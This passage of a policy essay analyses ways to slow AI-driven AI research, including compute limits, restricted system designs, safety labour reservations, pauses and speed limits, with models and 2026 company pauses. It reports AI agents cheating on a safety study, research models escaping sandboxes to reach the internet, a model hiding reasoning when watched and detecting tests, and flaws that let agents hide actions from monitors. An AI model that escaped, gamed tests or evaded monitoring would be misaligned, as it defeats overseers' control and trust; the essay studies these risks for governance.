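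None of these rules requires anyone outside the company to approve a new system before it starts doing AI research. SB 53 comes closest to requiring a checkpoint, since the company has to review its risk assessments as part of the decision to use a model extensively. But a company could gradually move a model from experiments to routine work without ever deciding to use it extensively. The quarterly summaries might not help much either, because in the example with halving generation times, the last five generations together take about an eighth of a quarter.

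European law may cover more internal systems than companies expect. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model can fall under the AI Act even if the company never releases it. Kwon and Casper explain that the Act covers AI systems a company puts into service for its own use, and treats a model built into such a system as if it were on the market. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but they think that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify. Nobody has yet tested the boundaries of these rules.

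Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't easily see which systems a company uses internally. The state laws require summaries instead of the underlying test results, and neither provides for independent verification. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring companies to record every change to a system and let inspectors see the records. A company that broke the rules could lose the right to release new products until it complied. They also consider whistleblower protection essential, since employees may be the only people who know that a new system was put to use before anyone approved it. California's law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents, but New York's has no equivalent protection.

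## Choosing what kind of AI to build and what it may work on

Limits on compute and reviews between generations can apply to any kind of AI system. A company could also choose to build systems that are easier to control, or not use its systems for certain work. The best-known proposals would divide AI into many limited systems or cap what any one system can do. Both could make AI safer, but neither would slow AI research much. Restricting what AI systems work on affects the speed of research more directly.

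### A collection of services instead of one agent

Much early writing about superintelligence imagined a single system that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become smarter. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a collection of AI services instead. Each service would perform a task for a client, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft, with limited resources and time. Together the services could cover nearly every task, because one of them would develop new services.

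In this model, the systems that develop AI are separate from the systems they produce. Developers of a translation service, for example, would collect data from many copies of it, train a new version centrally, test it and release it. The service wouldn't improve itself and would stay the same until the next upgrade. Over time, people would do less of the technical work and spend more time describing what they want and judging the results.

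Drexler gives several reasons why people could stay in charge of this process. They can test each component separately and have independent AI systems criticise its design. Optimising a system for a limited task also discourages unrelated activity, which wastes resources. AI systems would have to be good at AI development before they could improve themselves into something dangerous, so developers could use that skill in ordinary research first. Companies would also have little reason to build a self-modifying general agent if services could already do everything it could.

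These arguments concern control rather than speed. Drexler regards automated AI research as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and thinks it doesn't need a self-modifying agent. A service that designs better training methods still speeds up the next round of research. In the reference case, A would take the same 6.7 months to go from 10 to 1,000.

Drexler even counts speed as an advantage. He argues that human participation may delay research, but that people can set its objectives and monitor it without taking part. He concludes that fast research need not sacrifice safety, partly because basic research need not affect the outside world directly. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against relying on that separation, since the agents were supposed to be isolated. Drexler also concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents. Linked services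 might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and services would make it easier to build such an agent on purpose.

Even so, dividing AI into services could make other measures easier to apply. A company could limit the compute its AI-development services use, or require human approval of what they produce, without affecting its translation service. The main drawback is that separate components may take more work to build and perform worse than one large general model. An auditor could notice a breach if a service changed between releases, kept information it should have deleted, or used far more compute than its task needed.

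### Distilling capable systems into small ones

In an earlier proposal, Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, considered what people could do if AI systems became capable of rapid self-improvement before anyone knew how to control them. MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how little information it takes to specify something. The proposal has four steps:

1. Have a capable AI system produce the smallest possible system that can still pass a wide range of learning tests. This system should be able to learn almost anything but know very little, because vocabulary, history and plans for acting in the world take up space and the tests don't require them.
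2. Teach copies of the small system only what each needs for its job, and record what they were given to learn.
3. Return each copy to an earlier saved state after a task, so that it can't build up knowledge from the tasks it receives.
4. Combine several of these specialists to solve larger problems.

One specialist AI might design hypersonic aircraft, for example, without knowing anything about language or politics. But it can be hard to predict what a very intelligent system could infer from the little it has been taught, and Drexler warns that safe components can combine into a risky system.

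Distillation also leaves the research loop largely intact. Drexler expects the small system to retain the kind of knowledge found in mathematics, logic and computer science, which is mainly what AI research needs. A specialist system with no knowledge of politics might still be able to design its successor. Today's language models may also be hard to distil in this way, because they get their general abilities and their knowledge of the world from the same huge collections of text.

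A specialist AI is less useful because it can't draw on other fields or on its own past work. A breach of these limits would be fairly easy to test for. If an AI meant only to design aircraft could answer questions about politics, then either somebody had taught it more than the records showed or it had inferred more than anyone expected.

### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) argues that people should not build superhuman general-purpose AI, at least for now. He wants indefinite hard limits on the total computation used to train a model and on how fast the model runs. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his later essay *Keep The Future Human*, describes the systems to avoid as those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is not such a system because it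 is highly capable but narrow. Neither is a small language model, which is general but not autonomous or very capable. He argues that systems with two of the three properties would need careful management.

Aguirre's reason is that people would lose control of a system with all three. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably care about what people want, and even an obedient one might work too fast for anyone to follow. He compares its owner to a chief executive whose entire staff works 100 times as fast as she does, and who would soon approve decisions she didn't understand. He would therefore limit how fast systems run as well as their training.

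Aguirre would set the limit near the leading systems of 2024. GPT-4 took roughly 10^25 calculations to train. Running such a model takes an estimated 560 trillion calculations per token, so matching the speed of human thought, at about seven tokens a second, takes about 10^15 to 10^16 calculations a second. He argues that nobody knows where the danger begins and that stopping will only get harder.

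Many useful systems would fit under these limits. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about one hundred-thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-4. Developers could also combine several systems that communicate in language people can read. Aguirre notes that a limit would favour designs like Drexler's because it would rule out the main alternative, a single model trained with enormous amounts of computation.

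But a limit on computation doesn't directly limit ability. Aguirre himself expects better algorithms and data to produce considerably more capable systems from the same amount of training computation, so the limit would have to keep falling. Companies have also built much more capable systems since 2024. A limit at the original level would now require them to withdraw products that people rely on, and Aguirre says it is exceedingly difficult to roll back systems after release.

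A rule based on the three properties would avoid this problem because it concerns what a system can do, not how much computation went into it. But the rule would still allow, with careful management, a highly autonomous system that was superhuman only at AI research, because such a system wouldn't be general. That system would be enough for an intelligence explosion. To slow the loop, the rule would have to treat AI research as a special case and limit autonomy there, for instance by having people start and approve each experiment.

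The main drawback of a ceiling is slower progress in fields such as medicine, which *Engineering the future* acknowledges. Aguirre argues that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later if people waited until it was safe to proceed, though this leaves out those who die before then.

Detecting a breach would require continuous records of chip use. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a company with 100,000 chips could perform 10^25 calculations in about three days, which an occasional inspection could easily miss. Excessive autonomy would appear in activity logs as long series of actions nobody had requested. Keep The Future Human would also require a numerical estimate of how likely a system is to exceed its limits, and a justification for it. Ideally, the justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system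 down. At present, such proofs are possible only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

### Keeping AI off capability research

A company could also keep its AI systems as they are but forbid them to do capability research, meaning work that makes AI more capable. If people could sustain the reference case's initial pace of research without AI, and their number stayed constant, software efficiency would take 66 years to go from 10 to 1,000, as it does when total AI labour is constant.

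This result depends on very strict enforcement. If 1% of AI labour went into capability research anyway, the passage would take about 20 years, and if 10% did, it would take a little over four. Even a small share matters because AI labour grows with A and human labour doesn't, so by the time A reaches 100, 1% of the AI workforce does as much research as the entire human workforce. These figures assume that the human and AI workforces start out equal. If the AI workforce were already much larger, an even smaller share would shorten the passage just as much.

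The ban would be expensive, since AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies. It would also be hard to define, because correcting an error in training code is capability research, but answering a researcher's question about statistics might not be. A narrower ban could let AI systems help with code but not choose and run experiments by themselves, though this would leave part of the feedback loop in place. Auditors could look for AI-written code in training software, or for human research teams whose output grows much faster than their headcount.

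### Reserving AI labour for safety

A less drastic rule would reserve a share of AI labour for safety research. If s is the reserved share, the reference case becomes:

dA/dt = 1.5 · (1−s) · A^1.4

Reserving half of AI labour therefore delays capabilities exactly as much as halving compute. Going from 10 to 1,000 takes 13 months either way. But the reserved labour does safety research throughout those 13 months, whereas a company gets no use from chips it gives up.

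| Share reserved for safety | Time for A to go from 10 to 1,000 | Safety work done, in years of the original AI workforce's labour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 months | 0 |
| 25% | 8.9 months | 22 |
| 50% | 13 months | 66 |
| 75% | 27 months | 197 |
| 90% | 5.6 years | 591 |

Reserving half of AI labour for safety research gives it as much work in 13 months as the whole original AI workforce could do in 66 years. But about 80% of that work comes in the last 3.8 months, when A is between 100 and 1,000. If testing a safety method takes a week, only about 16 successive rounds of tests would fit in that time, however many researchers there were. Reserving labour is therefore not a full substitute for slowing down.

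The rule would also have to reserve chips for safety experiments. If it moved only the AI researchers to safety work, capability research would keep all its experimental compute, and the safety researchers couldn't test their ideas.

### What automated safety researchers have achieved

The value of reserved labour depends on how good AI is at safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and revealing private information.

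For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. An agent would read about earlier methods, propose a new one, write it up before seeing any results, and train the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. They had up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it significantly reduced the small model's general abilities.

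A method's score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closed. Anthropic, which published the study in August 2026, reports scores from 26% to 96%, depending on the fault. The best methods also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The AI agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a person.

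Another test is more relevant to an intelligence explosion, where each generation of AI might have to help make the next one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging, but the two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version had already received some alignment training. A larger jump between generations could be much harder to manage.

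All ten faults also had established tests. During a fast transition, the most dangerous faults might be new ones that nobody knows how to measure, or ones that appear only after a system has worked for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The improvements might not last. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, AI agents also beat human researchers, but The Decoder reports that the results disappeared in production.

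A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The division into researchers, monitors and a separate scoring program resembles Drexler's services, except that the researchers and monitors all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Drexler considers diversity among AI systems essential for independent checks, and a monitor might well miss a fault it shares with the system it checks.

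### If safety findings also speed up capabilities

The calculation for reserved labour has so far assumed that safety research does not raise A. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research contributes a fifth as much to capabilities as the same amount of capability research. On that assumption, reserving half of AI labour would lengthen the passage to 11 months instead of 13. If safety research contributed half as much as capability research, the passage would take 8.9 months, and most of the delay would be gone.

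The true figure is unknown, and it can't be determined from Chen and colleagues' study, because they rejected methods that made a model less capable but not methods that made it more capable. Anthropic has made the study's software public, and someone who replaced its safety tests with tests of coding ability would have the beginnings of an automated capability researcher. Safety research can also speed up capabilities indirectly, because companies will hand more research over to systems they trust.

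Some kinds of safety work probably contribute much less to capabilities than others. Developers can use a better test for deception to learn about a model without improving it, whereas a new training method might work just as well for purposes other than safety. A regulator could give companies full credit for work on such tests and only partial credit for work on training methods. It could also require companies to measure whether a new safety method makes models more capable before they use it elsewhere.

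A company that reserves AI labour for safety research would do less of the research that improves its products, and competitors without the same rule would gain on it. The easiest way to cheat would be to relabel capability research as safety research. Software efficiency rising too quickly would be one warning sign. When A is 10, efficiency should double in about 4.4 months if half of AI labour is reserved, and in 2.2 months if none is. If a company claims to reserve half but its doubling time is close to 2.2 months, that would suggest either relabelling or safety research that contributes a great deal to capabilities.

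If the company had to publish its safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposes, outsiders could investigate whether it was safety or capabilities work. Other developers could also use the safety methods, but they would get any capability improvements too, so a regulator might prefer to have auditors inspect the riskiest findings in private.

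## Pausing or capping the speed of progress

A pause stops some or all AI development for a time, while a speed limit lets it continue at no more than a set rate. Depending on when it happens, a six-month pause can nearly double the time AI spends in the critical window, or it can backfire and cut that time by more than a third.

### Moving the curve or stretching it

Calero pictures AI capability as a curve that rises over time. A pause that ends before the critical window shifts the rest of the curve to the right, so AI reaches the window later but passes through it at least as quickly as before. A slowdown during the window stretches the curve, so AI takes longer to pass through the same range of capabilities.

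In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly distinguishes pausing from "pacing", which means choosing how fast AI development proceeds. He thinks halting progress and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve in practice, so its supporters can promise almost anything.

Calero warns that if people don't use the extra time in the window to prepare, it mainly gives thieves longer to steal model weights and other developers longer to catch up. Preparation at one level of capability also has diminishing returns. Researchers who have spent a year studying the same systems may need slightly more capable ones to learn much more. Calero therefore prefers slow progress to a complete stop, though he thinks the best policy might be to slow down on the way into the window, pause there for a while, and then let capabilities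 grow slowly again.

### What builds up during a pause

If a government bans large training runs for six months, companies still design, make and install better chips. Researchers may also keep finding better algorithms, which adds further to the overhang. When the ban ends, AI companies can train a larger and better-designed model than they could have before it, and investors may pay for an even larger one because they expect a bigger return. Capability then rises faster than it would have without the ban.

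To see how much this matters in the reference case, suppose that the computing power available for research grows 2.5-fold a year. A pause stops all AI research for six months, and the company can use its new chips only afterwards. It restarts with 1.58 times as much computing power (the square root of 2.5), so all later progress is 1.58 times as fast. If the pause comes just before A reaches 10:

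time from 10 to 1,000 = 6.7 / 1.58 ≈ 4.2 months

If the pause comes when A is 100, the company has already taken 4.8 months to get there from 10. It then waits for six months, and the rest of the passage takes 1.2 months instead of 1.9:

time from 10 to 1,000 = 4.8 + 6 + 1.2 = 12 months

| When the six-month pause begins | Time for A to go from 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No pause | 6.7 months |
| Just before A reaches 10 | 4.2 months |
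| Just after A reaches 10 | 10.2 months |
| When A is 100 | 12 months |
| Just before A reaches 1,000 | 12.7 months |

The difference between the second and third rows is so large only because the calculation assumes that preparation becomes more useful all at once where the window begins. In reality, the change is probably gradual. But the table shows how much the value of a pause depends on where the window begins, which nobody knows.

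The calculation is also slightly biased against pauses, because the reference case includes new chips only if there is a pause. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year throughout, the passage would take 3.1 months without a pause and 2.0 months after a pause just before the window. If the pause came earlier, at the moment of full automation, the passage would take 2.4 months. This fits Calero's argument that an overhang does less harm when it has more time to wear off before the window. A pause at an A of 100 would still lengthen the passage a great deal, to 8.8 months.

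A ban on training new models that lets research continue could be worse than stopping everything. Suppose such a ban begins just before A reaches 10, and existing AI systems spend the six months looking for better algorithms on the original chips. By the end, they have found enough to raise A to about 35. The first model trained after the ban jumps straight to that level, before anyone has had a chance to study the systems in between. With the extra chips, A reaches 1,000 2.2 months later.

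An overhang also makes a pause harder to enforce over time, because the forbidden capability becomes cheaper to reach. If each year a dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing power and algorithms became three times as efficient, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $130 million after a year and $18 million after two. More companies and countries could afford it, and each would gain more by breaking the rule. Calero thinks a government might eventually have to let capabilities rise faster or restrict the inputs themselves. Stopping the construction of chip factories, or telling academics what they may study, would be extremely costly.

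Very long slowdowns might partly reduce the overhang they create. Calero points out that chipmakers improve largely by producing in volume, so a five-year limit on research compute could reduce demand enough to slow chip progress too. But chips are currently so scarce that demand might stay above supply anyway. He isn't confident about either effect. The limit could also stay in place until progress tapers off naturally, for instance because algorithms are close to their maximum efficiency, which would leave little to catch up on.

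### A date, a threshold or a speed limit

A fixed pause is the easiest to check. Inspectors have to confirm that the forbidden training or research has stopped, but they don't have to measure capability. The dates are hard to choose, because someone has to guess months ahead when AI will be in the critical window.

A pause triggered by a capability threshold avoids that guess. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a general pause but includes pacing among his principles for legislation. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he would stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed a set level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers this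 to limits on compute and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds, but he doesn't propose specific values for them.

Such a threshold works only if evaluators can measure capability quickly. Suppose that, in the reference case, the threshold is an A of 316 and evaluators take 30 days to confirm that a company has crossed it. By then A is about 1,700, so the pause begins after the window has closed and adds no time to the passage. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to allow for progress made during the evaluation.

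Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for danger before pausing to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Westover also objects to letting a safety case end the pause, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and might end up approving dangerous development. A minimum length for the pause would help, because the company would gain less from rushing the auditors.

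A speed limit, one of the restrictions on Ord's list, caps the capability gained each month. Suppose that A may rise by at most 20% a month:

time from 10 to 1,000 = ln(100) / ln(1.2) ≈ 25 months

In the reference case, this limit has no effect until A is about 2.6, because progress is slower than 20% a month before that. It then restricts the company more and more. Its major advantage over a pause is that the regulator doesn't have to know when the window opens.

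The limit also does well under other assumptions. If r were 1.07, progress would rarely exceed 20% a month inside the window, so the limit would slow progress very little. If progress began with a jump from 1 to 10 in six weeks, a limit already in force would spread the jump over more than a year.

Compliance would be hard to measure, however. Cunningham and colleagues' conversion equates a 20% gain in software efficiency with about 1.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, barely more than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Inspectors would have to detect a gain that small every month, in models the public has never seen. A quarterly limit would be easier to measure, but it would let a company make a 1.7-fold gain all at once. New models arrive in steps anyway, so in practice a speed limit would restrict how large each step is and how soon the next may follow.

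| Measure | Time for A to go from 10 to 1,000 | What inspectors have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause on fixed dates | 4.2 to 12.7 months | Whether the forbidden work has stopped |
| Six-month pause when A reaches 100 | 12 months | Capability, with little delay, and whether it is safe to resume |
| Speed limit of 20% a month | 25 months | Small monthly gains in unreleased models |

Speed limits don't prevent an overhang either. During the 25 months, computing power would grow almost sevenfold. If the limit then ended overnight, A would, according to the formula, double in about a day and a half instead of 11 days. Generation times would probably prevent a doubling that fast, but officials would still have to relax the limit gradually. Calero suggests planning the whole path in advance, with officials able to override it, or using automatic circuit-breakers that slow development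 whenever a measure passes a set level. Both would avoid waiting for a slow committee to make each decision. Combining the speed limit with a cap on research compute could keep down the number of unused algorithms that pile up.

### Reasons to pause early

The strongest reason for pausing early is uncertainty about when the window opens. A pause just before A reaches 10 is counterproductive if the window opens at 10, but falls inside the window if it opens at 5. Calero accepts that a full pause could be right if nothing gives advance warning of dangerous capabilities, or if harm rises very suddenly. It could also be right if work close to the danger is not much more useful than earlier work, or if preparation takes so long that only a complete stop leaves enough time.

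A pause also gives people practice in stopping and restarting work. A company that has never stopped its largest training run may not know which other work depends on it, or what evidence it would want before restarting. Short pauses can provide this practice with little downside. In the reference case, a one-month pause just before the window would shorten the passage only from 6.7 to 6.2 months.

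Early pauses could also help build institutions. Calero sees a case for introducing a weak slowdown early, when it is politically easier, and tightening it as evidence of danger accumulates. He also sees a case against this, which is that a government that can slow AI down will do so even when another tool would be better.

The AI Futures Project wants much more than practice and thinks AI research should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If this worked, a pause before the window could add a lot of time inside it, but if it failed, the overhang would remain.

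### The 2023 letter and the companies' pledges

The best-known proposal for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in 2023 after the release of GPT-4. It asked AI developers to stop training more powerful systems for six months, but the leading developers didn't. Calero argues that even a successful pause would have given people more time when they knew little about the risks, and no more time during the critical window. This is probably right about the direct effect, but companies and governments would have learned how to verify a pause three years before they had a more urgent reason to want one.

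Anthropic later made its own pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed the pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025. According to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

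These exceptions are understandable, since a company that stops alone loses customers, investors and staff to its rivals. But they make the pledges weakest when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should be able to slow or pause AI development, but that this would work only if the leading companies took part and could prove it. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought there was "zero chance" of a slowdown.

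### The pauses of July to September 2026

Within a few months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else. They did so because of a series of security failures in their own systems, not because of an agreed capability threshold.

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then checked each job before letting it resume. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

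In August, OpenAI went further and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It had found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out critically dangerous cyberattacks. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, using smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards, and restarted the large run on 28 August.

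Under the new monitoring, if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity that caused it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

Anthropic also stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations.

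OpenAI's broadest pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them with tools, including in evaluations. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown faults that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults, tightened its network restrictions and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

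| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face incident | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | Varied; many jobs still paused in mid-August | A security check of each job |
| OpenAI, August | The same incident, and evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Stronger security and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
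| OpenAI, September | A model gained internet access | Training and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Faults fixed and internet access blocked |

In each case OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported in October that they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

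Evidence about a model's behaviour is even harder to judge. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. A company could therefore use tests that reveal little about the model's normal behaviour to meet its conditions for resuming.

### What has happened since

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft, and he said no incident had prompted it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research is continuing, that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work with more than 100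 to follow, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a sacrifice the delay is. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that reproduces Amodei's announcement, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time improving them anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. It accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had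 already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk.

The delay may also do little to slow capabilities, because most research continues. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model predicts it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents someone from stealing the next model.

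Anthropic's other new measure is closer to a speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security work can start sooner. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference in length to competitive pressure.

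Lifland estimates that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, lengthening the period between them by roughly 1.5 to 3 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the transition, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively.

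*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results, with a 60-day wait delaying superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delaying it by 37. It also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so this isn't independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capability research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

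OpenAI's leaders have moved in the same direction. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits, adjusted over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he mainly disagrees with supporters of a pause about whether anyone could enforce it.

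## Coordinating developers and governments

A developer that slows down alone can stay slow only while its lead lasts. In the example with halving generation times, month-long reviews delay the tenth generation by ten months. A developer would need a lead of more than ten months to hold every review and still reach that generation first.

Leads that long are probably rare. Epoch AI estimates that closed models lead open ones by about four months, and the UK's AI Security Institute has measured leads of four to seven months on cyber tasks. A four-month lead would leave time for four of the ten reviews, or for ten reviews of 12 days each. A seven-month lead would leave time for seven, or for ten reviews of three weeks each.

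Neither figure measures one company's lead over its nearest rival, which for a company with a closed model is usually another such company. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both figures also come from models that outsiders could test, and a company's internal systems may be further ahead. A lead in hacking may differ from a lead in AI research, and a rival that stole the leader's model would eliminate either lead.

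A company does best to save its lead for the critical window. If two companies follow the same growth curve four months apart, the second stays four months behind however fast they grow. If the first used its whole lead inside the window, going from 10 to 1,000 in the reference case could take 10.7 months instead of 6.7. The table shows how much lead some of the earlier measures would use up if only one company adopted them, and only inside the window.

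| Measure | Lead it uses up |
|---|---|
| Month-long reviews of three-month generations, with all research stopped | About 4 months |
| Half as many research chips | 6.7 months |
| Speed limit of 20% a month | About a year and a half |
| 75% of AI labour reserved for safety | About 20 months |

Giving up a lead also gets harder as progress speeds up. When the first company's software efficiency reaches 10, a rival four months behind is at 3.6. When the first company reaches 1,000, the rival is at 28. The same four-month lead has grown from a 2.8-fold advantage to a 35-fold one, and the company may be tempted to use that advantage instead of giving it up to work on safety.

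This arithmetic is consistent with the gap between the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Over ten generations, 14-day waits add up to 4.6 months and 60-day waits to almost 20 months. The actual delay is shorter, because research continues with the older model during each wait, but only the 14-day wait is close to what a company could accept if it acted alone.

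The calculation is too pessimistic if rivals depend on the leader's ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, argues in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

### Plan A

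The most detailed proposal for a coordinated slowdown is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario of what the group recommends, not a prediction. In the scenario, which the group calls Plan A, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, and hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* describe the main steps:

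1. The two governments declare their computing infrastructure, trace existing chips through customer records, and take joint control of the supply of new ones.
2. The whole world temporarily stops training new models while they negotiate.
3. Chips move to licensed data centres, which inspectors from the other country may visit.
4. Training resumes under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. Companies have to publish their algorithms.
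5. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems of that level work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres until people can trust them with more.

New chips would be easier to control than existing ones, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo estimates that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

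The plan's supporters oppose going as slowly as possible because they expect any deal to weaken with time. Astral Codex Ten points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Dangerous systems would also keep getting cheaper to train, and once a university's computers were enough to train one, inspectors could no longer be confident of finding every project.

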